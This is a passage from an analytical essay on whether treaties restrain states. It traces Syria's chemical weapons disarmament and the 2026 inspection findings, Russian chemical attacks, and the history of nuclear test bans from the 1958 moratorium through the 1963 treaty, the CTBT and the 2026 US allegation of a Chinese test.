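The norm against gas still mattered in two ways. First, it helped produce the threat. By the summer of 2013 the war had killed more than 100,000 people, nearly all with ordinary weapons, and the United States had not intervened directly to stop it. Yet it prepared to strike Assad over a gas attack that caused a small share of the deaths. Price would credit the taboo for this, and it is hard to find a purely military explanation, although Washington also worried that the weapons would spread.

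The convention also helped in a practical way, by supplying a routine for declarations and inspections and a body of trained inspectors. Airstrikes could have hit depots and aircraft, but they might have released the agent and would have missed whatever had been moved. By the middle of 2014, despite the civil war, about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals had left Syria. All of the declared chemicals removed that year have since been destroyed, along with 27 declared production facilities, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Syria would not have declared its chemicals without the threat of force, but that threat alone could hardly have removed so much.

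As the danger of an American attack faded, Assad cheated. His forces used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018, and the United States answered each attack with airstrikes. The first strikes did not prevent the second attack, and Iklé might have predicted this, since the punishment left Assad no worse off overall. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. Syria did nothing, and in April 2021 it became the first member to lose its voting rights, which cannot have mattered much to Assad by then.

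Even so, Assad could no longer use 1,300 tonnes of weapons material. Many of the later gas attacks used chlorine, a common industrial chemical that is far less lethal than sarin and that Syria could lawfully keep for civilian use. Accession probably made Assad's chemical attacks less deadly, but it did not stop them.

### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at sites in northern and central Syria. Syrian officials counted more than 70, along with raw ingredients for sarin (The National, 2026). Some of the bombs were of the type dropped on Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets matched those fired at Ghouta, according to *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026). A British diplomat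 told the Security Council that the find disproved Assad's repeated claims that he had no active program after 2014 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*).

In June Syria declared another production facility, a chemical used in making nerve agents, two storage sites and a number of empty munitions. The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus in July. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions the OPCW had seen destroyed since 2014. The bombs were empty, as the American delegate's description in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026) shows. In early November an OPCW team identified what it believes is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from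 ousted regime* (2026).

Much of Syria's program is still unaccounted for. By May 2026, OPCW inspectors had settled only 7 of the 26 problems they had raised with Syria's declaration since 2014. Beyond the 26 sites Syria had declared, they had information on more than 100 others that might have had a role in the program, and had visited just over 20. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he doubts the declaration will ever be completely accurate. He partly blames Israeli airstrikes, some of which hit chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall to keep the contents from extremists.

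Inspectors suspected from 2014 onwards that Assad's declaration was incomplete, so verification partly worked, but finding the weapons required a government that wanted them found. The new authorities have arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, by their own count. Their cooperation is closer to codification than anything Assad did. They had no wish to keep weapons that had killed Syrians, and they also had reasons to seek foreign approval. The convention gives them a way to prove to outsiders that the weapons are gone.

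### The four states outside

The OPCW has 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. Israel signed the convention in 1993 but has never ratified it, while the other three have not signed.

Egypt, which used mustard gas and phosgene in Yemen in the 1960s, says it will not join the convention while Israel stays outside the NPT, so its refusal is partly a bargaining position about nuclear weapons. Israel long cited its neighbors' chemical weapons as a reason not to ratify. Syria's accession in 2013 tested that argument, because Israel's most threatening chemical rival was apparently disarming under inspection. After the discoveries of 2026, Israel can fairly reply that Syria had not disarmed, but it did not ratify even when the disarmament looked genuine.

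Neither Israel nor Egypt admits to having chemical weapons, and neither is known to have used them in war since the convention entered into force. Stigma may explain both the silence and the restraint, but military circumstances may too, since Israel has a strong air force and, by nearly every outside estimate, nuclear weapons, while Egypt has been at peace with Israel since 1979. It is not publicly known whether either state still has a stockpile, so outsiders cannot tell whether the convention has led them to give anything up.

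North Korea denies having chemical weapons, but few governments believe it. In February 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. He died within the hour, and the United States blamed the North Korean government. The denial suggests that even North Korea sees some disadvantage in openly possessing chemical weapons, but stigma has not led it to disarm. South Sudan became independent only in 2011 and has no known chemical weapons program. Its absence from the convention probably has more to do with the limited administrative capacity of a new and poor state than with military plans.

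The trade limits have failed to bring in these four. They can add little pressure on North Korea, which is already under much broader sanctions, and Egypt and Israel have stayed out despite them for more than a quarter of a century. The limits may have done more to persuade states that did join. The convention began with 87 members, and a government with a chemical industry and no interest in chemical weapons had good reason to join before the limits took effect. But such a state gave up no weapons by joining, so its membership adds little to the treaty's effect on restraint.

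### Russia

Russia finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017. Six months later, someone in Salisbury, England, put a nerve agent on the door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. He and his daughter survived, but a woman who later handled the discarded poison died. In August 2020 a similar poison nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. OPCW laboratories confirmed the chemical findings in both cases. Both agents belonged to the Novichok group, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret, and neither was in the stock Russia declared. Britain blamed the Russian state for the Salisbury attack and Western governments blamed it for Navalny's poisoning, but Moscow denied responsibility for both.

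An assassin needs only a few grams, and no inspection system could reliably find so little. These attacks are therefore weak evidence about whether the convention can stop a state from preparing for chemical warfare. They do suggest that someone in Russia kept the knowledge and some of the material, and thought the legal and diplomatic risk worth taking.

Ukraine says Russian forces have used munitions filled with tear gas or other toxic chemicals on the battlefield in more than 14,000 cases since 2022. About 3,000 of these left soldiers needing medical attention, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). Western intelligence agencies have found that Russian forces use the gas to drive soldiers out of their trenches so they can shoot them, Dunya News reported in *Dozens of countries call on Russia* (2026). In 2024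 the United States also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. The Kremlin called the charge baseless.

In November 2026 the OPCW circulated a Ukrainian report that said a Russian drone had dropped a tear gas grenade into a trench in September 2024. Laboratories designated by the OPCW confirmed that samples from the scene contained CS, a common tear gas. The OPCW also found that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met OPCW standards, according to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026). The conclusion that Russian troops dropped the grenade is Ukraine's own, and rests partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. On 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop, and asked for the OPCW's procedures to be used to identify those responsible.

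Russia's envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, said that the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct channel. In July, he accused Ukrainian forces of using munitions containing chloropicrin on 6 January and 17 April 2026 (Aleshin, 2026, *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия*). The laboratory results make it hard to doubt that CS was in the trench. They cannot establish who put it there, though few explanations other than Russian use are plausible for a Ukrainian trench under attack by Russian drones.

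If Ukraine is right about even a small part of the 14,000 cases, the ban on tear gas in war has not restrained Russia much. The ban was always one of the convention's more demanding rules. American forces used tear gas widely in Vietnam, and the US government argued that the Geneva Protocol allowed it. Tear gas is cheap, police forces can legally hold large amounts of it, and commanders may think it too mild to provoke a serious foreign response.

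The public accusations against Russia do not include large-scale use of nerve agents, which made up most of the 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents it destroyed. In nearly five years of war, Russian commanders have often had reason to want a weapon that could clear trenches. They may have held back because nerve agents would endanger their own troops, or because Western governments might have responded by giving Ukraine much more help. Destroying the stockpile may also have locked in restraint, since Russia would have had to rebuild its arsenal while other governments were watching for it.

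## The 1963 treaty that moved nuclear tests underground

Nuclear explosions are much harder to hide than nerve agents, so there is a good record of which states stopped testing and when. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain twice agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. They began an informal moratorium in November 1958, which collapsed in September 1961, and then signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. None of the three has tested in the atmosphere since. Although the same governments made both agreements within five years, it is hard to tell what legal form added, because the moratorium covered every nuclear test while the treaty left underground tests legal.

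### The moratorium of 1958–61

Fallout created the pressure to halt nuclear testing. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about 1,000 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb and spread radioactive dust over the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Burr and Montford (2003) trace what followed in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, using declassified American documents. President Eisenhower complained that May that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and thought a halt would help. His Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviets.

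In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping nuclear tests on its own. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Eisenhower then offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries hurried through a last round of tests that autumn, then stopped testing for almost three years without a treaty or inspectors.

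By the spring of 1960 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had nearly agreed on a treaty that would ban everything except small underground tests. They left the number of inspections to be settled at a summit in Paris, but the chance of agreement disappeared after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was under pressure from his military to resume testing, and he did so on 1 September 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin. President Kennedy responded with underground tests two weeks later. He had pledged on taking office not to resume testing in the air, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, but he resumed those tests in the spring of 1962.

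The three states set off 246 explosions in the sixteen months after the moratorium ended. That rush suggests that the moratorium had been holding back tests that weapons designers wanted, so an informal promise did cause restraint for a while. But Khrushchev could end it suddenly. The Soviet Union set off 58 atmospheric explosions in the last four months of 1961 and had probably begun preparing for them while the moratorium was still in force.

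### A smaller promise

Talks on a complete ban continued after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 but failed over inspections. American negotiators had once wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory. Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev would not go above three. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", an example of what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off. The American position also rested partly on a mistake by Air Force analysts, who had overestimated how many small Soviet earthquakes inspectors would have to distinguish from tests. The work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

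The three governments therefore banned only the tests that each could detect from outside the others' territory, which were those in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. An underground explosion breaks the treaty only if its debris crosses a border. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued in April 1963 for vigorous testing "in all environments". They accepted the treaty once Kennedy met their conditions on further testing and better monitoring, and the Senate approved it 80 to 19.

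The yearly counts below come from *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, a table in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The atmospheric figures include a few underwater tests.

| Year | US, USSR and UK: atmosphere | US, USSR and UK: underground | France: atmosphere | France: underground | China: atmosphere | China: underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
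| 1957 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1958 | 101 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 58 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1962 | 117 | 60 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1965 | 0 | 53 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1966 | 0 | 66 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1967 | 0 | 59 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1968 | 0 | 73 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
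| 1969 | 0 | 65 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1970 | 0 | 55 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1971 | 0 | 47 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1972 | 0 | 51 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1973 | 0 | 41 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1974 | 0 | 44 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1975 | 0 | 41 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1976 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 1978 | 0 | 52 | 0 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| 1979 | 0 | 47 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 1980 | 0 | 41 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 0 |

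From 1964 to 1980, the three original parties set off 877 underground explosions, or about 52 a year. From 1951 to 1958, before the moratorium, they had averaged 36 tests a year, nearly all in the atmosphere. If the treaty's purpose was to slow the development of weapons, this increase strongly supports the codification argument. Kennedy had also hoped to stop the bomb from spreading, though some of his advisers doubted that a ban that allowed underground tests could do it. India, which had joined the treaty, exploded its first nuclear device underground in May 1974 without breaking the ban on atmospheric tests.

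Compliance was good but not perfect. Many underground tests leaked radioactive material into the air, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* (2025). It also cites strong evidence that a flash over the southern ocean in 1979 was an atmospheric test, probably by Israel with help from South Africa. Both countries were parties to the treaty, and no government has officially confirmed this account.

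The treaty required a bigger change from the Soviet Union than from the United States. By the end of 1962 the United States had tested underground 89 times and the Soviet Union twice. Soviet tests fell from 79 in 1962 to none in 1963 and nine in 1964, and did not outnumber American ones until 1976. No underground site could have contained the largest Soviet bomb, which exploded with a force of about 50 megatons in October 1961. But Soviet designers had just collected data from 136 atmospheric explosions in sixteen months, so they may have had less need for further data.

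### Why the treaty outlasted the moratorium

Fallout explains why the governments chose to ban atmospheric tests, but not why they did so in 1963. Protests over fallout were already loud in 1961 and 1962, when both superpowers went back to testing in the air.

Progress in underground testing also does not easily explain the treaty's timing. Eisenhower proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere in April 1959, and American negotiators raised the idea again in 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev refused until the late spring of 1963. Cameron attributes the change to Khrushchev's failure in Cuba, which persuaded him that confrontation was no longer worth pursuing. Khrushchev had also fallen out with China, and the American negotiator Averell Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty in order to isolate Beijing.

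The missile crisis probably best explains when the treaty was signed, but it doesn't explain why the treaty lasted. A crisis over Berlin had been enough to end the moratorium, yet the treaty survived the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan and the hostility of the early 1980s. Legal obligation may have helped, since a party has to give three months' notice before leaving. But the underground exception probably mattered more, because it let governments test new warheads in shafts in Nevada or Kazakhstan without breaking their promise, as they would have had to do in 1961.

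The original parties had also paused before they signed. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests, and the Soviet Union conducted none that year. This is weak evidence that the treaty merely codified restraint, because the superpowers had always tested in series, and pauses of several months between them were normal. The best evidence on whether the pause would have become permanent without a treaty comes from the two nuclear states that refused to join.

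### France goes back to the atmosphere

France carried out four atmospheric tests in the Algerian desert in 1960 and 1961, followed by 13 underground tests up to 1966, according to the French Senate. It had moved underground before the treaty existed. In July 1966, it resumed atmospheric testing over atolls in French Polynesia.

General de Gaulle's government chose Polynesia as a test site in July 1962, a year before the treaty. Algeria became independent that year, but France also wanted bigger explosions. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 10* (2025) contains testimony from the historian Jean-Marc Regnault, who found a record of a secret meeting in November 1958. Officials at the meeting concluded that the Sahara was unsuitable because a powerful explosion in the air might contaminate much of Africa, and the rock at the underground site was too fragile. France tested its first hydrogen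 bomb in Polynesia in August 1968.

According to an official history by the French atomic energy commission, CEA (2025), the moratorium and the treaty interfered with French testing and made other states' opposition harder to manage. CVCE's *Dépêche circulaire du Quai d'Orsay sur les expériences atomiques françaises* (2014) records that by October 1963 the foreign ministry was sending instructions to every embassy because it expected a campaign against the tests. France still carried out 46 atmospheric tests in the Pacific. It held none in 1969, the only such year, because it was short of money.

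France is a useful but imperfect guide to what the superpowers might have done without a treaty. It is imperfect because France was still developing its first hydrogen bomb, while the superpowers had tested theirs in the 1950s. But France already knew how to test underground and returned to atmospheric tests when they were more useful. This makes it harder to believe that Washington and Moscow would have given up atmospheric tests completely on their own.

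### The court cases

On 9 May 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice. Australia asked the judges to declare further atmospheric tests in the South Pacific unlawful and to order France to stop. France replied that the court manifestly had no jurisdiction and sent nobody to the hearings, according to the court's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974). On 22 June the judges told France that, while the case was pending, it should avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries. France began a new series the next month and held another in the summer of 1974.

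On 8 June 1974 the office of France's new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, said that "in view of the stage reached" in its nuclear program, France could move underground after that summer's tests. Papers in the International Court of Justice's case file show that New Zealand's government replied that this was not an unqualified renunciation and that joining the treaty would be more reassuring. Its caution was justified. In October a New Zealand newspaper reported that France was keeping its options open in case the military insisted on more atmospheric tests, and had ruled out signing the treaty (The Press, *No test assurance*, 1974).

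The judges closed the case on 20 December, holding by nine votes to six that France's public statements had legally bound it to stop, so there was no dispute left to decide. The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)* explains that such a promise can bind a state even if nobody formally accepts it or offers anything in return. France thus took on a legal duty much like the treaty's, at least in the South Pacific, without joining it.

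France explained the timing by saying that its program was ready, and the technical record supports this. According to the CEA, the 1973 tests proved a new trigger design that would make hydrogen warheads lighter, and that August a Mirage fighter dropped a live tactical bomb. France's first underground test in the Pacific followed in June 1975, nine months after its last atmospheric one. Preparing a site under an atoll takes time, so engineers had probably started before the judges ruled, and perhaps before Giscard took office.

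Being able to test underground did not give France a reason to do it, however. Underground tests cost more, and those in Polynesia reached only about 150 kilotons up to 1988, according to the Nuclear Weapons Databook Project. Without foreign pressure France could have kept testing in the atmosphere, and SIPRI's *French Nuclear Tests in the Atmosphere* (1974) notes that the 1973 protests were particularly vigorous. Most plausibly, pressure gave France its reason to move underground and technical readiness determined the date. The court had little effect on either series of tests, but its judgment made it harder for France to use the option it had kept open in October.

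Not all of that pressure came from the treaty. Some African governments had temporarily broken off relations with Paris over the Saharan tests, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive. But the treaty did help critics distinguish atmospheric tests from underground ones. In June 1974 Britain protested against the French atmospheric tests at about the time it was exploding its own nuclear device under the Nevada desert. When a member of Parliament pointed this out, a minister replied that there was an "absolute difference" between the two (Hansard, 1974). They did differ in fallout, but it also suited Britain that the treaty prohibited the French kind of test and not its own.

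### China stops later

China carried out 23 atmospheric tests between October 1964 and 16 October 1980, and nobody took it to court over them. It had tested underground as early as 1969, so it could have moved its smaller tests there eleven years before it did.

China may have delayed ending its atmospheric tests until it had finished testing its largest weapons. *China's Nuclear Tests* reports that Chinese tests reached 4,000 kilotons between 1976 and 1980 but only 15 kilotons in the next five years. China may also have accepted smaller tests to improve foreign relations, since its government was then opening up to the West, but there is less evidence for this. It formally promised not to test in the atmosphere only in 1986, according to the United Nations' *Cessation of Nuclear-Weapon tests*. By then it had not done so for more than five years, so the promise codified existing restraint.

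### What was promised and how

France and China never joined the treaty, but both stopped testing in the atmosphere and have not resumed. Their record suggests that a treaty was not essential. Their promises to end atmospheric tests have lasted for decades without one, while the moratorium, an informal promise that covered every test, lasted less than three years.

Two cases complicate this. Kennedy's pledge not to test in the air was also narrow and informal, but he abandoned it after about fifteen months because the Soviet Union was testing in the air. The treaty may therefore have been valuable mainly because it committed both rivals at once. The voluntary halts to all testing that began in the 1990s have lasted far longer than the 1958 halt, so an informal promise can be demanding and still last, at least when governments have less need to test.

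The treaty probably prevented many atmospheric explosions, especially Soviet ones, and the fallout from them. Its parties complied so consistently because it required little else of them. They could keep developing new warheads, and they did, testing at a faster rate than in the 1950s.

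## The Comprehensive Test Ban: observed without being in force

The 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, and governments took another 33 years to agree on a ban that covered them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. The UN General Assembly adopted it in September 1996, but it has never entered into force. Testing has nearly stopped anyway. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, the Vienna organization that monitors the ban, told diplomats in Geneva that states set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the fifty years after 1945, or one every nine days (Floyd 2026, *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*). In the thirty years since the treaty opened for signature, they have announced fewer than twelve.

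States have kept a rule that no treaty in force imposes on them, so the case seems to separate a norm from binding law. But signatories still have a weak legal duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. In September 2016 the five permanent members of the Security Council declared that a nuclear test would do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). The duty comes with no inspections, and a government could argue that it ends once the government announces that it will not ratify, as the first Trump administration did in 2018. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, so they do not have this duty.

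### The halts came first

The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced a halt a year later. France suspended its tests in April 1992. That autumn the US Congress halted American tests for nine months, against the wishes of President George H. W. Bush's administration. The law allowed up to 15 more tests before the end of September 1996, and after that the United States could test only if another state did. President Clinton gave up the 15 tests as a gesture of goodwill, according to SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from a German research institute. Britain tested at the American site in Nevada, so the American halt ended British testing too, whether or not the British government wanted it to.

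Formal talks on the treaty began only in January 1994. By the timing test, the treaty codified a halt that four of the five established nuclear powers had already begun. But the 1992 law also required the president to plan for a complete ban by September 1996, so Congress already had a treaty in mind. *30 years later* (Hall 2026) recounts that France and China strained the talks by announcing that they needed to test more first. France, one of the four, broke its halt with six tests between September 1995 and January 1996. China, which had never joined the halt, tested twice a year during the negotiations. Its last test was on 29 July 1996, eleven days before the talks ended.

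Of the five, China is the strongest candidate for a case of the treaty causing restraint. It had no moratorium to codify, had tested far less than the superpowers, and stopped testing when the text was ready. But the timing also fits the possibility that China signed only once it had finished testing, and so gave up little. Both explanations may be true, since the treaty could have set a deadline that Chinese scientists hurried to meet and then ruled out tests they would have wanted ten years later.

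The United States maintained its halt on testing despite the Chinese and French tests, whereas the moratorium of 1958–61 collapsed as soon as one party resumed testing. By the mid-1990s Washington had much less to fear from what another state might learn by testing.

The totals below count simultaneous explosions as one test.

| State | Tests | Last known test | Position on the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
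| United States | 1,054 | September 1992 | signed; Senate rejected it in 1999 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 715 | October 1990 | ratified 2000; revoked 2023 |
| Britain | 45, including 24 in Nevada | November 1991 | ratified 1998 |
| France | 210 | January 1996 | ratified 1998 |
| China | 45 | July 1996 | signed, not ratified |
| India | 3 | May 1998 | not signed |
| Pakistan | 2 | May 1998 | not signed |
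| North Korea | 6 | September 2017 | not signed |

### Why it is not in force

Negotiators wanted the ban to bind every state that might be able to build a bomb. They listed 44 states that had taken part in the talks and had nuclear reactors, and required all 44 to ratify the treaty before it could enter into force. India objected to being on the list and blocked agreement in Geneva. The treaty's supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

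The rule gave each of the 44 a veto. Eight have never ratified, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Six of these nine are in the table, and the others are Egypt, Iran and Israel. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Its opponents doubted that the American arsenal would stay reliable without tests, and that anyone could verify a ban in Russia and China. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, to put itself on the same footing as the United States, but it did not withdraw its signature.

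None of these decisions led to an open test. Britain and France, which ratified, have been no more restrained in this respect than the United States and China, which did not. Russia's conduct did not visibly change when it ratified or when it withdrew its ratification. France did dismantle its test site in Polynesia, while the United States, Russia and China kept theirs, but it had announced the end of its testing two years before it ratified.

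The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, has a similar history. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. SWP attributes the delay in its entry into force, until 1990, to accusations of cheating and mutual distrust, but both governments had said they would respect the limit in the meantime. Seismologists later found that American analysts had overestimated Soviet yields, because the rock at the main Soviet site carries shock waves better than the rock in Nevada. The promise was also easy to keep, since both sides could go on testing below the limit, and each carried out roughly 300 more underground tests before the treaty entered into force.

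### Why the established powers stopped

The simplest explanation for the halt in testing is that the superpowers had little left to learn, since more than 1,700 tests between them had produced designs they trusted. This fits the order in which states stopped, with France and China holding out for a last series. It does not explain why China has not openly tested since, because China has more new warheads to design than its rivals and less data to work from. Its arsenal has doubled in recent years, from 300 to 600 warheads, and SWP cites a projection of 1,500 by 2035. Its 45 tests also used poorer instruments than American ones.

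Laboratory work has replaced some of what tests provided. The United States spends $10 billion to $16 billion a year on "stockpile stewardship", which uses supercomputers, X-ray machines and lasers to check that its warheads will still work. Since 1992 it has also carried out 34 subcritical experiments, in which explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Fission in these experiments releases about as much energy as 0.1 milligrams of TNT. The directors of the weapons laboratories and the commander of American nuclear forces review the program every year, and if they judged it inadequate, the United States would resume testing. SWP argues that the newer methods show why a weapon works, whereas a test mainly shows that it does.

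But stockpile stewardship is partly a product of the treaty. Clinton promised the laboratories long-term support for it in 1995, when he wanted their backing for a complete ban. Without a ban in prospect, Congress would have had less reason to pay for such an expensive substitute. The long halt has also made testing slower to resume. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, could carry out a basic test in six to ten months. A fully instrumented test would take two to three years to prepare, and tests for a new type of weapon would take up to five. This is a weak form of lock-in, since a president could still have a basic test carried out within a year.

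A third explanation is that states fear how their rivals would respond. If the United States tested, others would follow and would learn more from each explosion than American scientists would. Experts interviewed by Losey in *Experts* (2025) made this argument, as do Rodgers and Bermudez in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. It explains American restraint well, but it is a poor explanation of China's, because if China would gain the most from a general return to testing, as many experts believe, it has no reason to fear provoking one. Beijing may disagree with them, perhaps because it expects a new round of testing to come with a larger American build-up. If it agrees, something else must deter it from testing openly.

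Stigma could be deterring governments from testing. Floyd thinks the treaty established a norm against testing, and that verification made this possible. The CTBTO has 307 certified facilities, out of a planned 337, which monitor the ground, sea and air for explosions and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles. Together they can identify an explosion equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 percent of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. However, the organization built the network after 1996, when all five established nuclear powers had already stopped testing, so it cannot have caused the halt. It has probably helped sustain it, since each government can see that the others are not carrying out ordinary tests. Institutionalists would call that reassurance, and it would work even on governments that felt no shame about testing.

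### India, Pakistan and North Korea

India and Pakistan are a better test of these explanations, because in 1998 they had tested little, had no simulation program comparable to the American one and had not signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.

India had exploded one device in 1974. In December 1995 American satellites spotted preparations for another test, and Washington pressed the Indian government not to go ahead. India tested on 11 and 13 May 1998. Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May, although the Clinton administration had offered it aid to hold back. The treaty may have hastened the Indian tests. India was on the list of 44, and some of its strategists, who may have influenced the decision, feared that foreign pressure to sign would eventually leave it unable to test.

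The punishment was quick but did not last. The Security Council condemned India and Pakistan, Japan froze aid, and American law required Washington to cut off aid, arms sales and loan guarantees. The United States began waiving these sanctions within months and lifted most of the rest in September 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Both countries declared moratoria soon after their tests and have kept them for 28 years, most of that time without sanctions.

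India and Pakistan's record counts against the idea that states stop only when they have tested enough or can simulate the rest. In 2009, a scientist who had helped prepare India's tests said that the hydrogen bomb had fallen well short of its intended yield. The Indian government denied it, but the doubt gives India a technical reason to test again. Reciprocity explains Pakistan's restraint fairly well, because Pakistan tested only after India did and has said it will not be the first to resume. India's restraint has more to do with a bargain. In 2008, after India had restated its moratorium, the countries that export nuclear technology agreed to sell it reactors and fuel. Under American law, a new Indian test would end American participation in this trade. The reward is an example of linkage, but other governments would hardly have tied it to a halt in testing if they had not objected to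 testing.

North Korea tested six times between October 2006 and September 2017. The first explosion yielded less than one kiloton and the last well over a hundred. The Security Council imposed more sanctions after every test, with the support of China and Russia, but neither stigma nor punishment restrained a government that had so little trade and goodwill left to lose. North Korea announced a halt to testing in April 2018, before its leader met President Trump, and said at the start of 2020 that it no longer felt bound by that commitment. Still, it has not tested since 2017. Fear of more sanctions is an unlikely reason, because Russia has since become its ally and could veto them. North Korea may have got the warhead it wanted in 2017, or it may not want to anger China.

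### The dispute over June 2020

On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Nobody was sure what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests American nuclear weapons, and that some people took him to mean missile tests. The energy secretary soon played the announcement down. According to Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, Russia's defense minister nevertheless proposed that Russia prepare to test too, and said it could test at short notice at its Arctic site.

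The administration gave its explanation in Geneva on 6 February 2026, the day after the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, said Trump had been referring to secret Russian and Chinese tests. He said China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) reports that the United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory, and had expressed only "concerns" in 2019. China's foreign ministry called the charge completely groundless and a pretext for American tests, and urged Washington to recommit to the moratorium.

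The CTBTO's data do not settle the matter. On the day of the speech, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) reported that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On 17 February an American official said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. The same day, Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and said that these data alone could not establish their cause. The two statements are compatible, since a tiny tremor need not look like a test, but Osugi finds it unclear why the organization did not mention the events in its first statement.

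The American case depends on decoupling, the technique of exploding a bomb inside a large underground cavity. Much of the shock never reaches the rock, so distant sensors record a much weaker signal. The US government estimates the event at about 10 tons of TNT. In hard rock, decoupling reduces the apparent yield by a factor of about 20 to 40, so SWP calculates a real yield of 200 to 400 tons. It considers this too large for a permitted experiment and interprets the second signal as the cavity collapsing.

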